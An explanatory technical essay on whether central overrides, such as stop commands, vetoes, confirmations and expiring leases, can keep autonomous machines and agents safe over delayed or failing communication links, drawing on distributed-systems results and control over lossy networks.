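# Can a central operator's override keep autonomous agents safe when communications fail?

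## Central supervision and what an override needs

Under central supervision, machines or programs work by themselves while one station watches them and can step in. Operators of robotaxis, drones, field robots, power equipment and software agents rely on this arrangement. Here, an *agent* is a machine or program that senses and acts on its own between instructions. The *centre* is the station, including its people and software, that supervises many agents. An *override* is an instruction from the centre that takes precedence over what the agent would otherwise do. The agents handle routine work, and people remain available to make decisions on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. But those decisions have to reach the agent, often over a radio or mobile network, and it is an open question how useful they are when messages arrive late or not at all.

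Suppose a robot is carrying a shelf down a warehouse aisle at 2 metres per second when a worker steps over a barrier into the aisle. The robot's camera films him, but its software misclassifies him as part of the racking, so the robot keeps moving. The robot sends the image to the centre, where someone sees it, understands what it shows and presses stop. The command travels back, the robot's computer accepts it, and the brakes bring the robot to a halt.

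Every step costs distance. Suppose the picture needs t₁ seconds to reach the centre, the person t₂ seconds to decide, and the command t₃ seconds to return. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at rate a then covers

v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/2a

between the first picture and standstill. With made-up but plausible values (a tenth of a second each way for the messages, one and a half seconds for the person, braking at 2 metres per second squared) that comes to 4.4 metres. One more second of delay in each direction makes it 8.4.

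A *degraded link*, on which messages arrive late or sometimes not at all, therefore makes the stop command less effective by an amount that an engineer can estimate. During an *outage*, no messages pass between the centre and the agent, so the command has no effect. The worker then depends on the robot's *fallback*, which is what an agent does by itself when it is not allowed or not able to carry on as normal. A fallback should end in a *safe state*, in which the agent can remain without unacceptable risk. For this robot, that probably means standing still with the brakes on.

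A link can also fail in only one direction. If video still arrives but commands don't get through, the operator can see a collision coming but can't prevent it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of phrases such as "human in the loop", distinguishes an information loop, which makes a person aware of what the machine is doing, from a control loop, which acts on the machine. It places monitoring in the former, so a live video feed is not evidence that anyone can stop the machine.

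### Two meanings of "supervisory control"

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Unhelpfully, they use the same term for something else.

Central supervision by a human goes back to the MIT engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan and their 1967 IEEE Spectrum article *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. They considered a mechanical hand on the Moon, where the loop delay averages 2.6 seconds. An operator who steers the hand directly ends up making a move, waiting for the picture, and making another. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving the hand its own computer to process feedback and make simple decisions. The operator would set subgoals from time to time, adjust the machine's parameters, and compensate for its limited ability to make decisions.

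Sheridan later defined this in his book *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes his definition, in which human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs its own control loop. Because the programming is intermittent, an outage between two instructions may block neither of them, but it immediately cuts off the information the supervisor continually receives.

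*Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, places supervisory control at one end of a range and direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, at the other. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a paper on research needs for space, Sheridan had already written that one command station can supervise many robots and that the subordinate machine need not be far away.

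Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham gave "supervisory control" its other meaning in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Their supervisor is a formal controller with no person in it, so it lends itself to proof, whereas Sheridan's kind of supervision has to be studied through experiments with people. It observes the sequence of events in a system and, after each one, enables or disables some of the events that could come next. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) uses the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze, which represent autonomous vehicles in a factory. The supervisor opens and shuts doors so that the two never share a room and can always return to where they began, although it cannot control one of the doors. When the cat leaves its own room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. There are also events that no supervisor can disable,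 and Ramadge and Wonham's examples include the breakdown of a machine and the loss of a packet in a communication channel. A designer using this theory therefore has to assume that the packet may be lost and work out what behaviour is still achievable.

Most of these agents belong to *cyber-physical systems*, which the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), published by the American standards institute NIST, defines as "smart systems that include engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". A public working group wrote the framework, and it does not represent an official NIST position. The physical components make delay dangerous, since a moving vehicle keeps moving while a packet waits in a queue. A program that only edits code falls outside the definition, but people supervise it in much the same way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studies how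 developers oversee AI coding agents, starting from Sheridan's stages of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

### Four kinds of override

A central override can take several different forms. *Hector UI* (2025) describes a rescue robot that is subject to three of them. The operator can pause or stop the robot at any time during an autonomous mission (a *stop command*). The robot may ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim (a *confirmation*); a *veto* is the same power with the default reversed, so that the agent goes ahead unless someone objects. The operator can also give the robot a *change of task or area*, though in this design only after halting the current mission. A fourth form is *permission that must be renewed*, which engineers call a lease. It lets the agent act only until a set time, unless the centre extends it.

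| Override | What the agent does if no message arrives | Is a working link necessary at the moment of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Carries on | Yes |
| Veto | Goes ahead with the action it announced | Yes |
| Confirmation | Holds back from the action | No, provided that holding back is safe |
| Change of task or area | Carries on with the old task in the old area | Yes, unless the change arrived beforehand |
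| Permission that must be renewed | Carries on until the permission expires, then starts its fallback | No, but the danger can last until the expiry |

The main difference between a veto and a confirmation is how the agent treats silence from the operator. It goes ahead under a veto but waits under a confirmation. A designer can turn one into the other by changing a single rule, but requiring confirmation leaves many agents idle whenever the link is poor. Waiting can also be dangerous. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction until someone confirms its next turn is following its rule, but it can block an ambulance.

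Changing the rescue robot's mission takes two steps, a halt and then a new mission. If the halt gets through a bad link but the new mission does not, the robot stands idle, so an operator who only wanted to redirect it may stop it instead. That is presumably better than the reverse, in which the robot has received new orders but is still carrying out the old ones.

An older method, which Ferrell and Sheridan had working in the laboratory, stops a machine without a message. The basic action in the programming language for their mechanical hand was a movement in a given direction that ended when the sensors reached a specified state or the hand had gone a given distance. The operator could also tell the hand in advance to stop if it met an object. A person had already made the decision, and the hand carried it out at the moment of contact without using the communications link. This works only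 if somebody has thought of the hazard beforehand. The live override is for hazards that nobody thought of, so a designer cannot replace all of it with conditions set in advance.

### The claim in four premises

To say that a centre's override keeps an agent safe is to assert all of the following about a given hazard:

1. The centre knows of the hazard.
2. It decides in time.
3. Its decision reaches the agent in time.
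4. What the agent then does is safe.

An outage directly affects both what the centre knows about an agent and whether its commands reach that agent. The centre may still learn about the situation from other sources. A police officer may telephone, another agent nearby may film the scene, or a weather service may issue a warning. The centre can also infer from the silence that something is wrong, although in the first seconds nobody at either end can distinguish an outage from a late message. Delivery has fewer substitutes. Without a second channel that fails independently of the main one, even a correct and prompt decision cannot reach the agent.

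An override also depends on the operator's decision, which can fail even when the communications link works perfectly. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists among the features of supervisory jobs that good performance requires quickly absorbing large amounts of information and making fairly complex inferences. Sheridan also noted that supervisory control had advantages even without a communication delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object sometimes takes a quicker reaction than a distant operator can provide.

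An outage also makes that decision harder. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. Planning and programming mostly happen beforehand, and the agent keeps their results when the link drops. Monitoring and intervening stop. Diagnosis can continue, but only with the last data received, which may be out of date. Ferrell and Sheridan wrote in 1967 that a reliable remote machine needs little communication, whereas correcting a complex system after a failure may need a great deal. So the demand on the link is highest in an emergency, and an average figure for how often the link works will make the override look more reliable than it is.

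The four premises must also all hold at once. If each held in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 81. Independence is a generous assumption, because a storm that brings a tree down across the road may also bring down the communications mast, causing the hazard and the outage at the same time.

### When stopping is safe

Whether an override helps depends on what the agent does when it receives the command, or when it receives nothing. Usually, it stops. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not mention the connection between the button and the system, although its opening paragraph requires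 that people can effectively oversee the system for as long as it is in use, which is hard to reconcile with an outage of any length. The article also leaves the designer to work out how the system can halt safely, and some agents have no safe state they can reach quickly.

Stopping safely is easiest for the warehouse robot, because it moves slowly, needs no energy to stay where it is, and people can walk past it. But it still should not stop in front of a fire door or while holding a heavy load above someone's head.

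A car in the fast lane of a motorway can stop just as easily, but it is a hazard once it has stopped there. The warehouse formula also gives the stopping distance for the driver behind. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one and a half seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that driver needs 120 metres to avoid a stationary car. On a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the car from that far away. For road vehicles, engineers call the stopped state that is meant to reduce the risk the *minimal risk condition*. To reach a good one from the fast lane, the car must cross other lanes to a shoulder or an exit, so its perception, prediction and steering must keep working well for some time after the decision to stop. If the car is stopping because a camera has failed, it may not be able to do this.

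A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to carry it. Its safe state is on the ground after a landing, which may be many minutes away, and if the link is down it must fly until then without help. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. A supervisor of Ramadge and Wonham's kind could make the warehouse robot safe by disabling every movement, but the power to forbid is not enough for an aircraft, which must still be flown through an approach and landing.

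Shutting down is often the safest thing for a generator itself. The fuel or steam supply closes, the breaker opens, and the rotor runs down. But the grid loses that generator's output, and other generators have to make up the difference at once or the frequency falls. They can usually absorb the loss of one generator. If many generators are set to disconnect whenever they lose contact with the centre, however, a single fault in the control network could take them all off the grid together and leave a region without power, even though each machine is safe.

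## What messages and expiring permissions can guarantee

To make a stop command more dependable, engineers usually start by adding an acknowledgement that tells the centre the command has arrived. But the acknowledgement travels over the same link as the command, so it can be lost too. Adding more acknowledgements does not solve this problem, as the following short proof shows.

### The two generals

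Jim Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) introduced the classic military version of the problem to computing. Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start with no plan to attack and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

In a warehouse, the two sides are the centre and a robot. At noon, a technician has to enter the aisle where the robot is working. The centre wants either the robot to stop at noon and the technician to go in, or the robot to keep working and the technician to stay out. If the technician goes in while the robot is moving, it could hit them. If the robot stops without the centre's knowledge, it blocks an aisle through which the centre is routing other robots. If no message gets through, the robot keeps working and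 the technician stays out.

The centre sends "stop at noon" and the robot receives it, but the centre has no confirmation, so it cannot yet send the technician in. The robot returns an acknowledgement, which also arrives. The centre could now go ahead, but the robot has no evidence that its acknowledgement got through. If it didn't, the technician will stay out and the robot should keep working. The centre could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but it would then have no evidence that this new message arrived.

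Halpern and Moses (1990) prove by induction, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, that no exchange of this kind is long enough. Their proof applies to the robot as follows.

1. Suppose that some fixed set of rules always produces matching outcomes, and that under these rules the robot sometimes stops and the technician goes in. Of all the runs in which this happens, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
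2. That number is not zero, because without any messages the robot keeps working.
3. Consider the last message delivered before noon. Nothing reaches its sender afterwards, so the sender has the same information whether or not this message arrives, and will do the same thing at noon.
4. Now suppose that the message disappears, along with anything sent after it. The sender still carries out its half of the plan. Since the rules always produce matching outcomes, the other side must carry out its half as well.
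5. The robot has now stopped and the technician has gone in with one delivered message fewer than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

So rules that guarantee matching outcomes can never let the technician in, even on a day when every message happens to arrive.

Halpern and Moses explain this through what each side can know. They say a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every run consistent with what the processor has observed. When the stop command arrives, the robot knows about the plan. When the acknowledgement arrives, the centre knows that the robot knows. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, but guaranteed joint action requires every level at once, a state called common knowledge. To reach that state, according to *Common knowledge revisited*, each participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

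Unlimited delay has the same effect as loss. Halpern and Moses also show that even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

### What the proof leaves open

Although the theorem rules out certainty, Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about delivery, the generals can make it very likely that if one attacks, so does the other. If a link loses one message in ten, each independently of the rest, five copies of a stop command will all be lost about once in 100,000 attempts, which may well be good enough. But the losses may not be independent, since a lorry parked in front of the antenna will block all five copies.

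The requirement of matching outcomes is also stronger than the technician's safety demands. He only needs to stay out unless the robot has stopped. The robot can stop as soon as it receives the command and stay stopped until the centre releases it, while the technician waits for a message confirming that it is at a standstill. He will then never face a moving robot, whichever messages are lost. The message has to confirm the standstill itself, because the robot could receive the command and still fail to stop. The drawbacks are that the robot will sometimes stand idle unnecessarily, and the technician can never enter if the confirmation doesn't arrive.

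Even when every message arrives, uncertainty about the delay can prevent common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. When R2 sends a message, it must wait ε seconds before it can be sure that D2 has received it. D2 cannot tell which delay occurred, so it must wait a further ε seconds after receiving the message before concluding that R2 is sure, and R2 has to allow for that in turn. Each level takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels, so the processors never reach it, however small ε is. If every message took exactly ε seconds, its sending would become common knowledge after ε seconds. The same would be true if the processors shared a clock and the message carried its time of sending.

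A designer can put times in commands to help robots act together. Suppose two robots are carrying a long beam at 2 metres per second and the centre sends both of them "stop now". If one message arrives 0.3 seconds before the other, one robot travels 0.6 metres further than its partner and may pull the beam off it. "Stop at 12:00:05", sent early enough to reach both, avoids the problem to the extent that their clocks agree. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge for actions that only have to happen within a time ε of each other, and most machinery can tolerate a few milliseconds. A timed command doesn't help if one robot never receives it.

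### What silence can mean

After ten seconds without a reply, the technician's supervisor cannot tell whether the robot has stopped. The stop command may have been lost while the robot kept working, or the robot may have stopped and its confirmation been lost. The robot's computer may also have crashed with the wheels still turning, or the network may just be slow.

Without clocks and a limit on message delay, no program can tell a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch show why in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, as part of a proof published in 2002. Suppose an algorithm always gives an answer, and gives the right one whenever no message is lost. If it answers wrongly because messages are missing, those messages could still arrive after it has answered. The algorithm would then have been wrong even though no message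 was lost, which contradicts the assumption.

A related result concerns a group of computers that must agree on yes or no. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail, every protocol has some possible sequence of events in which the group never decides. The working computers cannot distinguish a failed computer from a slow one, so they cannot safely ignore it or wait for it.

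Real networks have clocks, and engineers can often put a plausible limit on delay. Gilbert and Lynch assume that a message either arrives within a known time t_msg or never arrives, and that the receiver needs at most t_local to process it. A sender who has no reply after 2t_msg + t_local can conclude that something was lost. If each message takes up to 0.2 seconds and processing takes up to 0.1, the wait is half a second. The sender still doesn't know whether the command or the reply was lost, so the robot may be moving or standing still.

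The same limit applies to the *heartbeat*, a short message sent at fixed intervals to show that the link and the sender still work. A monitor counts the heartbeats and declares the sender failed when too many are missing. Theorists judge such a monitor by its completeness (it eventually suspects every sender that crashes) and its accuracy (it does not suspect working senders). A timeout easily provides completeness. Accuracy depends on the network, because any heartbeat later than the timeout produces a false alarm. The monitor can lengthen its timeout after each mistake, and if delay has a fixed limit, the mistakes will eventually stop. But a fleet operator has to decide how to respond to the current silence without knowing whether they have stopped yet.

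In Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray describes two working computers that lose the telephone line between them. Each assumes the other is down and carries on serving customers. Each pays out $10, and their records no longer match. Similarly, a warehouse's control centre might give up on a silent robot and send another for the same shelf. Gray adds that, according to a mathematical model he helped to develop, a reliable system needs three or more nodes. With three, two that can still reach each other can outvote the one that is cut off, but a robot linked only to a single centre has no third node with which to form a majority.

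### The CAP theorem

Gilbert and Lynch's main result is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer of Berkeley had conjectured in 2000. According to the theorem, no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. *Consistency* here means that operations look as if they happened one at a time on a single machine, so a read returns the result of the latest completed write. *Availability* means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. A *partition* splits the network into groups and destroys every message between them.

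The same proof applies to a permission. Suppose the centre and an agent both hold the value "go" when a partition separates them, and the centre then changes the value to "stop". If the system is available, this change must finish even though no message can reach the agent. When the agent then looks up its permission, it must also get an answer. It has received the same messages as it would have if the centre had changed nothing, so the answer is "go". This contradicts the completed change, so the system is inconsistent.

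Giving each machine a timer does not remove the conflict. Gilbert and Lynch prove a second version of the theorem in which every node has a timer, and the agent will still find "go" however long it waits before looking up the value. Timers do make a weaker guarantee possible. A system can be fully consistent as long as every message arrives, give out-of-date answers only after a message is lost, and become consistent again once messages have arrived without loss for longer than some period t. For a fleet, t limits how long after reconnection an agent may keep using a permission that the centre has withdrawn. An operator could reasonably require a supplier to state t.

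The designer has to choose whether, during the partition, the agent continues on its old permission or refuses to act without a new one. Gilbert and Lynch remark that a system that ignores all requests is trivially consistent, and the same would be true of a fleet that never moves. The comparison with databases is limited, because a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second it waits for an answer, while a database that withholds one only keeps a customer waiting.

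### How a lease replaces the last message

With a lease, a permission that the centre has to keep renewing, this choice depends on time. The agent may continue to act until the lease expires and must refuse afterwards. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the idea for shared files in *Leases* (1989). In their example, a workstation fetches a program from a file server together with a ten-second lease. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it cannot reach one of them, it waits until that lease expires and then goes ahead.

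The technician's supervisor lacked that last step. To stop an agent, the centre stops renewing its lease and waits for it to expire. It can then treat the agent's authority as finished without hearing from the agent. Gray and Cheriton describe a version of this for files that many machines share. The server periodically broadcasts one renewal for all of those files and leaves out any file that is about to change, so it does not need to contact the holders individually. A warehouse operator could close an aisle to a whole fleet the same way.

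The centre can work out how long to wait. Let the lease have length L, and let r be the largest relative error between the two clocks, so that a period L on the agent's clock lasts at most about L(1 + r) on the centre's. The agent asks for a renewal and starts counting from the moment it *sends the request*. The centre can only reply after that moment. If its last renewal went out at time g, the agent's authority therefore ends no later than

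g + L(1 + r).

With a ten-second lease and clocks that agree to one part in a thousand, the centre waits 10.01 seconds. Message delay does not appear in the formula, but it would matter if the agent counted the lease from the arrival of the reply. A renewal delayed for a minute in a queue would then restore the agent's authority long after the centre had treated the lease as expired.

Delay instead eats into the useful part of the lease. Gray and Cheriton calculate the effective term at the holder as

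t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε),

where t_s is the term that the server grants, m_prop the travel time of a message, m_proc the time to process it at either end, and ε an allowance for clock error. On a link where travel and processing take 0.4 seconds and the clock allowance is 0.1, a three-second lease is good for 2.5 seconds. A half-second lease on the same link is good for nothing, and the agent would never be allowed to move.

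This is consistent with the two generals problem. Halpern and Moses prove that where communication is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. Their example is a shared clock, which makes it common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. They do not discuss leases, but an expiry similarly needs no message when it takes effect. A lease also guarantees less than the generals need, because the two sides can still disagree. If a renewal is lost, the agent stops while the centre still counts it as authorised. The disagreement that matters for the technician, in which the centre believes the authority has expired but the agent is still using it, cannot happen as long as the clocks and the agent's own enforcement work.

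Gray and Cheriton measured file traffic on an experimental operating system called V and found that a ten-second lease cut the messages needed for consistency to a tenth of what they were with no lease. Total traffic at the server fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level for a lease that never expires, so longer terms saved little more. Vehicles probably face a similar trade-off, in which longer leases mean fewer needless interruptions but give an unreachable agent more time to keep doing the wrong thing. The numbers don't transfer, though, because a lease that runs out at the wrong moment leaves a car standing in the road instead of delaying a read by milliseconds.

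An ordinary stop command corresponds to a lease that never expires. The later version of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton cite, worked roughly this way. If the server could not reach a machine, it let changes proceed anyway, and that machine might go on using old data until it next contacted the server. The designers limited the damage by having machines check in every ten minutes.

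### What the lease depends on

The guarantee depends on accurate enough clocks. If the centre's clock runs too fast or the agent's runs too slow, the agent can still be acting on a lease that the centre believes has expired. The opposite errors don't break the guarantee, but they cause extra traffic in a file system or needless stops in a fleet. Gray and Cheriton regard a known limit on clock drift as the minimum requirement. The two clocks need not show the same time of day, because the centre can state the lease as a duration.

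Something on the agent also has to enforce the expiry. A program might check its lease, find a tenth of a second left, freeze for two seconds while the computer does something else, and then carry out the approved movement after the lease has expired. If the main computer hangs, it will not check the lease at all. A careful designer gives the job to a separate timer that cuts power to the motors unless a valid renewal resets it. Engineers often call this a dead-man timer, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes arbitrary misbehaviour, including faulty clocks, so it does not cover an agent whose software ignores the expiry.

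The centre must also honour leases it granted before a crash, even if the crash wiped its records. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server stores the longest term it has granted and waits that long after restarting. A backup centre that takes over from a failed one should wait just as long before it assumes that an aisle is free.

Finally, the agent needs a safe state it can reach without help. The centre knows when the agent's authority ends, but the agent may need more time to come to rest. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop. The technician's wait must include this stopping time.

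If the modem at the centre generates the renewals, they show only that the modem has power, and they would keep arriving even if the supervision software froze and every operator left the room. A renewal is better evidence of supervision if the centre sends it only after checking that the software can still process an alarm and issue a command.

### False stops in a fleet of 1,000

If the centre renews a lease once a second and the lease lasts three seconds, an agent stops after missing three renewals in a row. Some stops are false alarms, where the agent and the centre are both working properly and the network has only dropped a few messages.

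If an operator sends one heartbeat a second to each of 1,000 agents, it sends 86.4 million a day. If each heartbeat has a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Stopping an agent after three missed heartbeats therefore causes about 86 false stops a day. For five in a row, the chance is one in ten billion, or one false stop in about 116 days. The distances below are how far a vehicle travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) between the last heartbeat it received and the end of the timeout, when it begins to brake.

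| Misses in a row before stopping | False stops in the fleet at 1% loss | False stops in the fleet at 2% loss | Travel at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 a day | 691 a day | 42 m |
| 4 | 6 a week | 14 a day | 56 m |
| 5 | 1 in 116 days | 1 in 3.6 days | 69 m |

On these figures, waiting two more seconds seems worthwhile, because it removes nearly all the false stops and adds only 27 metres of travel. Whether a particular vehicle should wait that long depends on what it might hit in those 27 metres and on how dangerous it is to stop.

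The figures also depend almost entirely on the assumption that losses are independent. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, because a vehicle behind a building now will probably still be there in a second. If the average loss remains 1% but half of missed heartbeats are followed by another miss, the three-miss rule produces about 108,000 false stops a day across the fleet, and the five-miss rule about 27,000. Nobody could run a service with that many false stops, yet the average loss alone would not distinguish this network from one with independent losses.

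Suppose every link fails at the same time for five seconds, as might happen when a central router restarts. Each agent misses five heartbeats, so all 1,000 stop under both the three-miss rule and the five-miss rule, though two seconds later under the five-miss rule. An operator who chose the five-miss rule expected about three false stops a year from random loss. This one outage causes more than 300 times as many, all in the same second and perhaps in the same city. Under a six-miss rule, the agents would keep running through this outage but would stop in one that lasted a second longer.

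This is *correlated failure*, in which many agents or links fail at once from a shared cause. Leases make it worse in one respect, because the whole fleet stops if the centre can't renew them. The operator can reduce this effect by giving agents leases of different lengths or by letting a second, independent station renew them. Different lengths spread the stops over time but let some agents run unsupervised for longer. With a second station, the first can no longer withdraw a permission simply by not renewing it, because the second may still renew it.

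### Trains, spacecraft and surgical lasers

Engineers built expiring permissions into train control long before robotaxis. In the radio-based form of the European Train Control System, a trackside centre sends each train a *movement authority*, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. The computer on the train works out where braking must begin and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The train will therefore stop by the end of its authority even if it receives no further message. Because the limit is a distance, it needs no clock. But if contact fails, the centre cannot simply wait and then give the track to another train. It must keep other trains off that stretch until it has evidence that the stretch is clear.

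A separate timer on the train measures the time since the last valid radio message arrived. When the timer runs out, the equipment carries out the reaction the railway has chosen, which may be to brake or to do nothing. Braking is less risky for a railway than for a car company, because the signalling system also keeps the following train away from the stopped one.

A spacecraft has nowhere to stop, so its timer serves a different purpose. A *command-loss timer* restarts whenever the craft accepts a command from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard software acts as if the craft's receiving equipment had failed, and tries a spare receiver, another antenna or a new orientation towards Earth. Here too, silence may only mean that the controllers had nothing to send. They therefore set the timer to days or longer, and must send a command before it runs out even if they don't need the craft to do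 anything.

Wireless medical devices can be even harder to keep safe, because sometimes neither of two states is safe for long. When a surgeon uses a laser on a patient's windpipe, oxygen from the ventilator can feed a fire, so the ventilator must pause while the laser fires. But the patient can go without oxygen only briefly. A ventilator that paused on one radio message and resumed only on another could suffocate the patient if the second message were lost.

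Two leases, one inside the other, deal with this. For example, the laser starts a 20-second timer when it requests permission to fire. The centre then tells the ventilator to pause, and the ventilator starts a 30-second timer and confirms. The laser may fire only after the centre passes on that confirmation. Because the laser's timer starts before the pause, the laser switches off at least about ten seconds before the oxygen returns, however late the messages are. If the confirmation takes 15 seconds, the surgeon gets 5 seconds of cutting. If it takes 25, the surgeon gets none, and the ventilator still resumes on schedule. The ventilator must also refuse another pause until the patient has had time to breathe. Otherwise, repeated valid requests could deprive the patient of oxygen even if every message arrived promptly.

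## Remote control with delayed and lost messages

A lease limits how long an agent may act without hearing from the centre. When the link is slow or intermittent, the centre can also try to control the agent directly. How well this works depends on how quickly the danger develops.

In this example, a remote operator has to notice a hazard and stop a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). The times below are illustrative.

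| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The camera records and encodes the picture | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| The picture travels to the centre | 0.125 s | 1.7 m |
| The operator understands it and decides | 5 s | 69 m |
| The command travels back | 0.125 s | 1.7 m |
| The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared | 2.3 s | 16 m |
| Total | 7.7 s | 90 m |

The agent travels 3.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds that the two messages together take, and 69 metres while the decision is being made. A link with no delay would only shorten the total distance from 90 metres to 87.

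Five seconds is plausible for someone who supervises several cars and first has to find the right screen. An operator already watching this car might need only 1.5 seconds, and with an instantaneous link the car would stop within 38 metres. With an onboard computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds, it would stop within 20 metres. If a child runs out from between parked cars 25 metres ahead, only the onboard computer can stop the car in time. The car also has to respond by itself when a cyclist swerves, a door opens, or a vehicle brakes hard just in front. It could leave such hazards to the operator in the table only if it drove no faster than about 16 km/h.

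The centre can still help with hazards that develop slowly or that the car detects from far away. It can also make decisions that the car can wait for in a safe state, such as whether to turn round at a flooded street.

### Machines that need constant correction

A car that receives no messages can at least brake, but a quadrotor or a robot balancing on two wheels has to keep correcting itself because any small error grows. If a central computer makes the corrections, the error keeps growing whenever a message is lost.

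Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), calculate how much loss the centre's estimate of such a machine can withstand. In the simplest case, a single number x describes the machine's state, such as its tilt, and changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance and a is a growth factor greater than 1. With a = 1.2, a tilt of 10 degrees becomes 12 after one step and 14.4 after two. At each step, a sensor sends a noisy measurement, which arrives with probability λ. The centre uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from a model and noisy measurements. When a measurement arrives, the filter corrects its estimate. Otherwise, it can only project the old estimate forward, and the error in the estimate grows by the factor a too.

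Long gaps are rare but do a lot of damage. The probability of n losses in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ, and such a gap multiplies the squared error by a²ⁿ. It therefore adds roughly ((1 − λ)a²)ⁿ to the average squared error. The sum over gaps of every length is finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which gives the condition

λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a growth factor of a = 1.2, more than about 31% of the measurements must arrive, and for a = 1.5, more than about 56%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = 1.25, which has a threshold of 36%. Just below the threshold, the error made the estimate practically useless for control. A slightly higher arrival rate reduced the error by about three orders of magnitude.

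Below the threshold, the average squared error grows without limit because the rare long gaps between measurements produce errors so large that they dominate the average. Each new measurement still brings the estimate back towards the truth, so it does not get steadily worse. According to *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009), the filter's uncertainty has a stable long-run distribution even below the threshold, and the threshold depends on the measure of error. For the average error instead of the average squared error, a replaces a² in the sum above, and the thresholds fall to about 17% and 33%.

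Neither average shows whether the machine is safe. Suppose a = 1.5 and the sensor sends ten measurements a second, of which 60% arrive. That is above the threshold, but about four times a minute the link loses at least five measurements in a row, and in that half second the error grows more than sevenfold. The machine stays safe only if it can tolerate an error that large.

The growth factor depends on how often the sensor reports. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) gives figures for the Pendubot, a laboratory robot with two links that a single motor has to balance upright. It has two unstable motions, which grow by factors of 1.061 and 1.033 every 5 milliseconds. The survey article *Estimation and Control over Lossy Networks* explains that when the unstable growth factors differ, the largest one determines the threshold for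 measurements. The Pendubot's measurement threshold is about 11%. If the sensor reported only every 50 milliseconds, the faster motion would grow by a factor of 1.8 between reports, and the threshold would be 69%. The threshold for commands is higher, about 17% at 5 milliseconds, because one motor has to correct both motions. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) calculates the measurement threshold for a much wider class of systems.

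### How many bits control needs

A link may deliver every message and still carry too little information. Suppose the centre knows that the tilt lies within a certain range. In one step, that range grows by the factor a. A message of R bits can tell the centre which of 2^R equal parts of the range contains the true value. The range therefore shrinks over time only if 2^R is greater than a, so the link must carry more than

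log₂ a

bits per step. This is the simplest form of the *data-rate theorem*. If a machine has several unstable motions, their logarithms add up.

For the Pendubot, the minimum is about 0.13 bits every 5 milliseconds, or 26 bits a second. Video for a human operator typically needs millions of bits a second, so a link that is too slow for video may still have ample capacity for balancing the machine. But the theorem assumes that every bit arrives correctly and on time, and a real controller needs more than the minimum to keep the error small.

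### The value of an acknowledgement

Acknowledgements make remote control considerably more robust, although they could not give the two generals certainty. In the model that Schenato and colleagues use, measurements arrive with probability γ and commands with probability ν, and a motor that receives no command applies no force. If the motor acknowledges each command within the same step, γ and ν have separate thresholds that they must exceed to keep the machine stable. For a machine with one motor and one unstable motion that grows by a factor of a each step, both thresholds are 1 − 1/a².

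Without acknowledgements, the centre does not know whether its last command took effect. The stronger the command was, the less certain the centre is about the machine's present state. Losses on one link then make losses on the other more harmful. If the measurements that do arrive are exact, the condition for this machine is

a²(γ + ν − 2γν) < γ + ν − γν.

If both links have the same arrival probability, that probability must exceed about 0.47 without acknowledgements, or 0.31 with them, for a = 1.2. For a = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.71 without acknowledgements and 0.56 with them.

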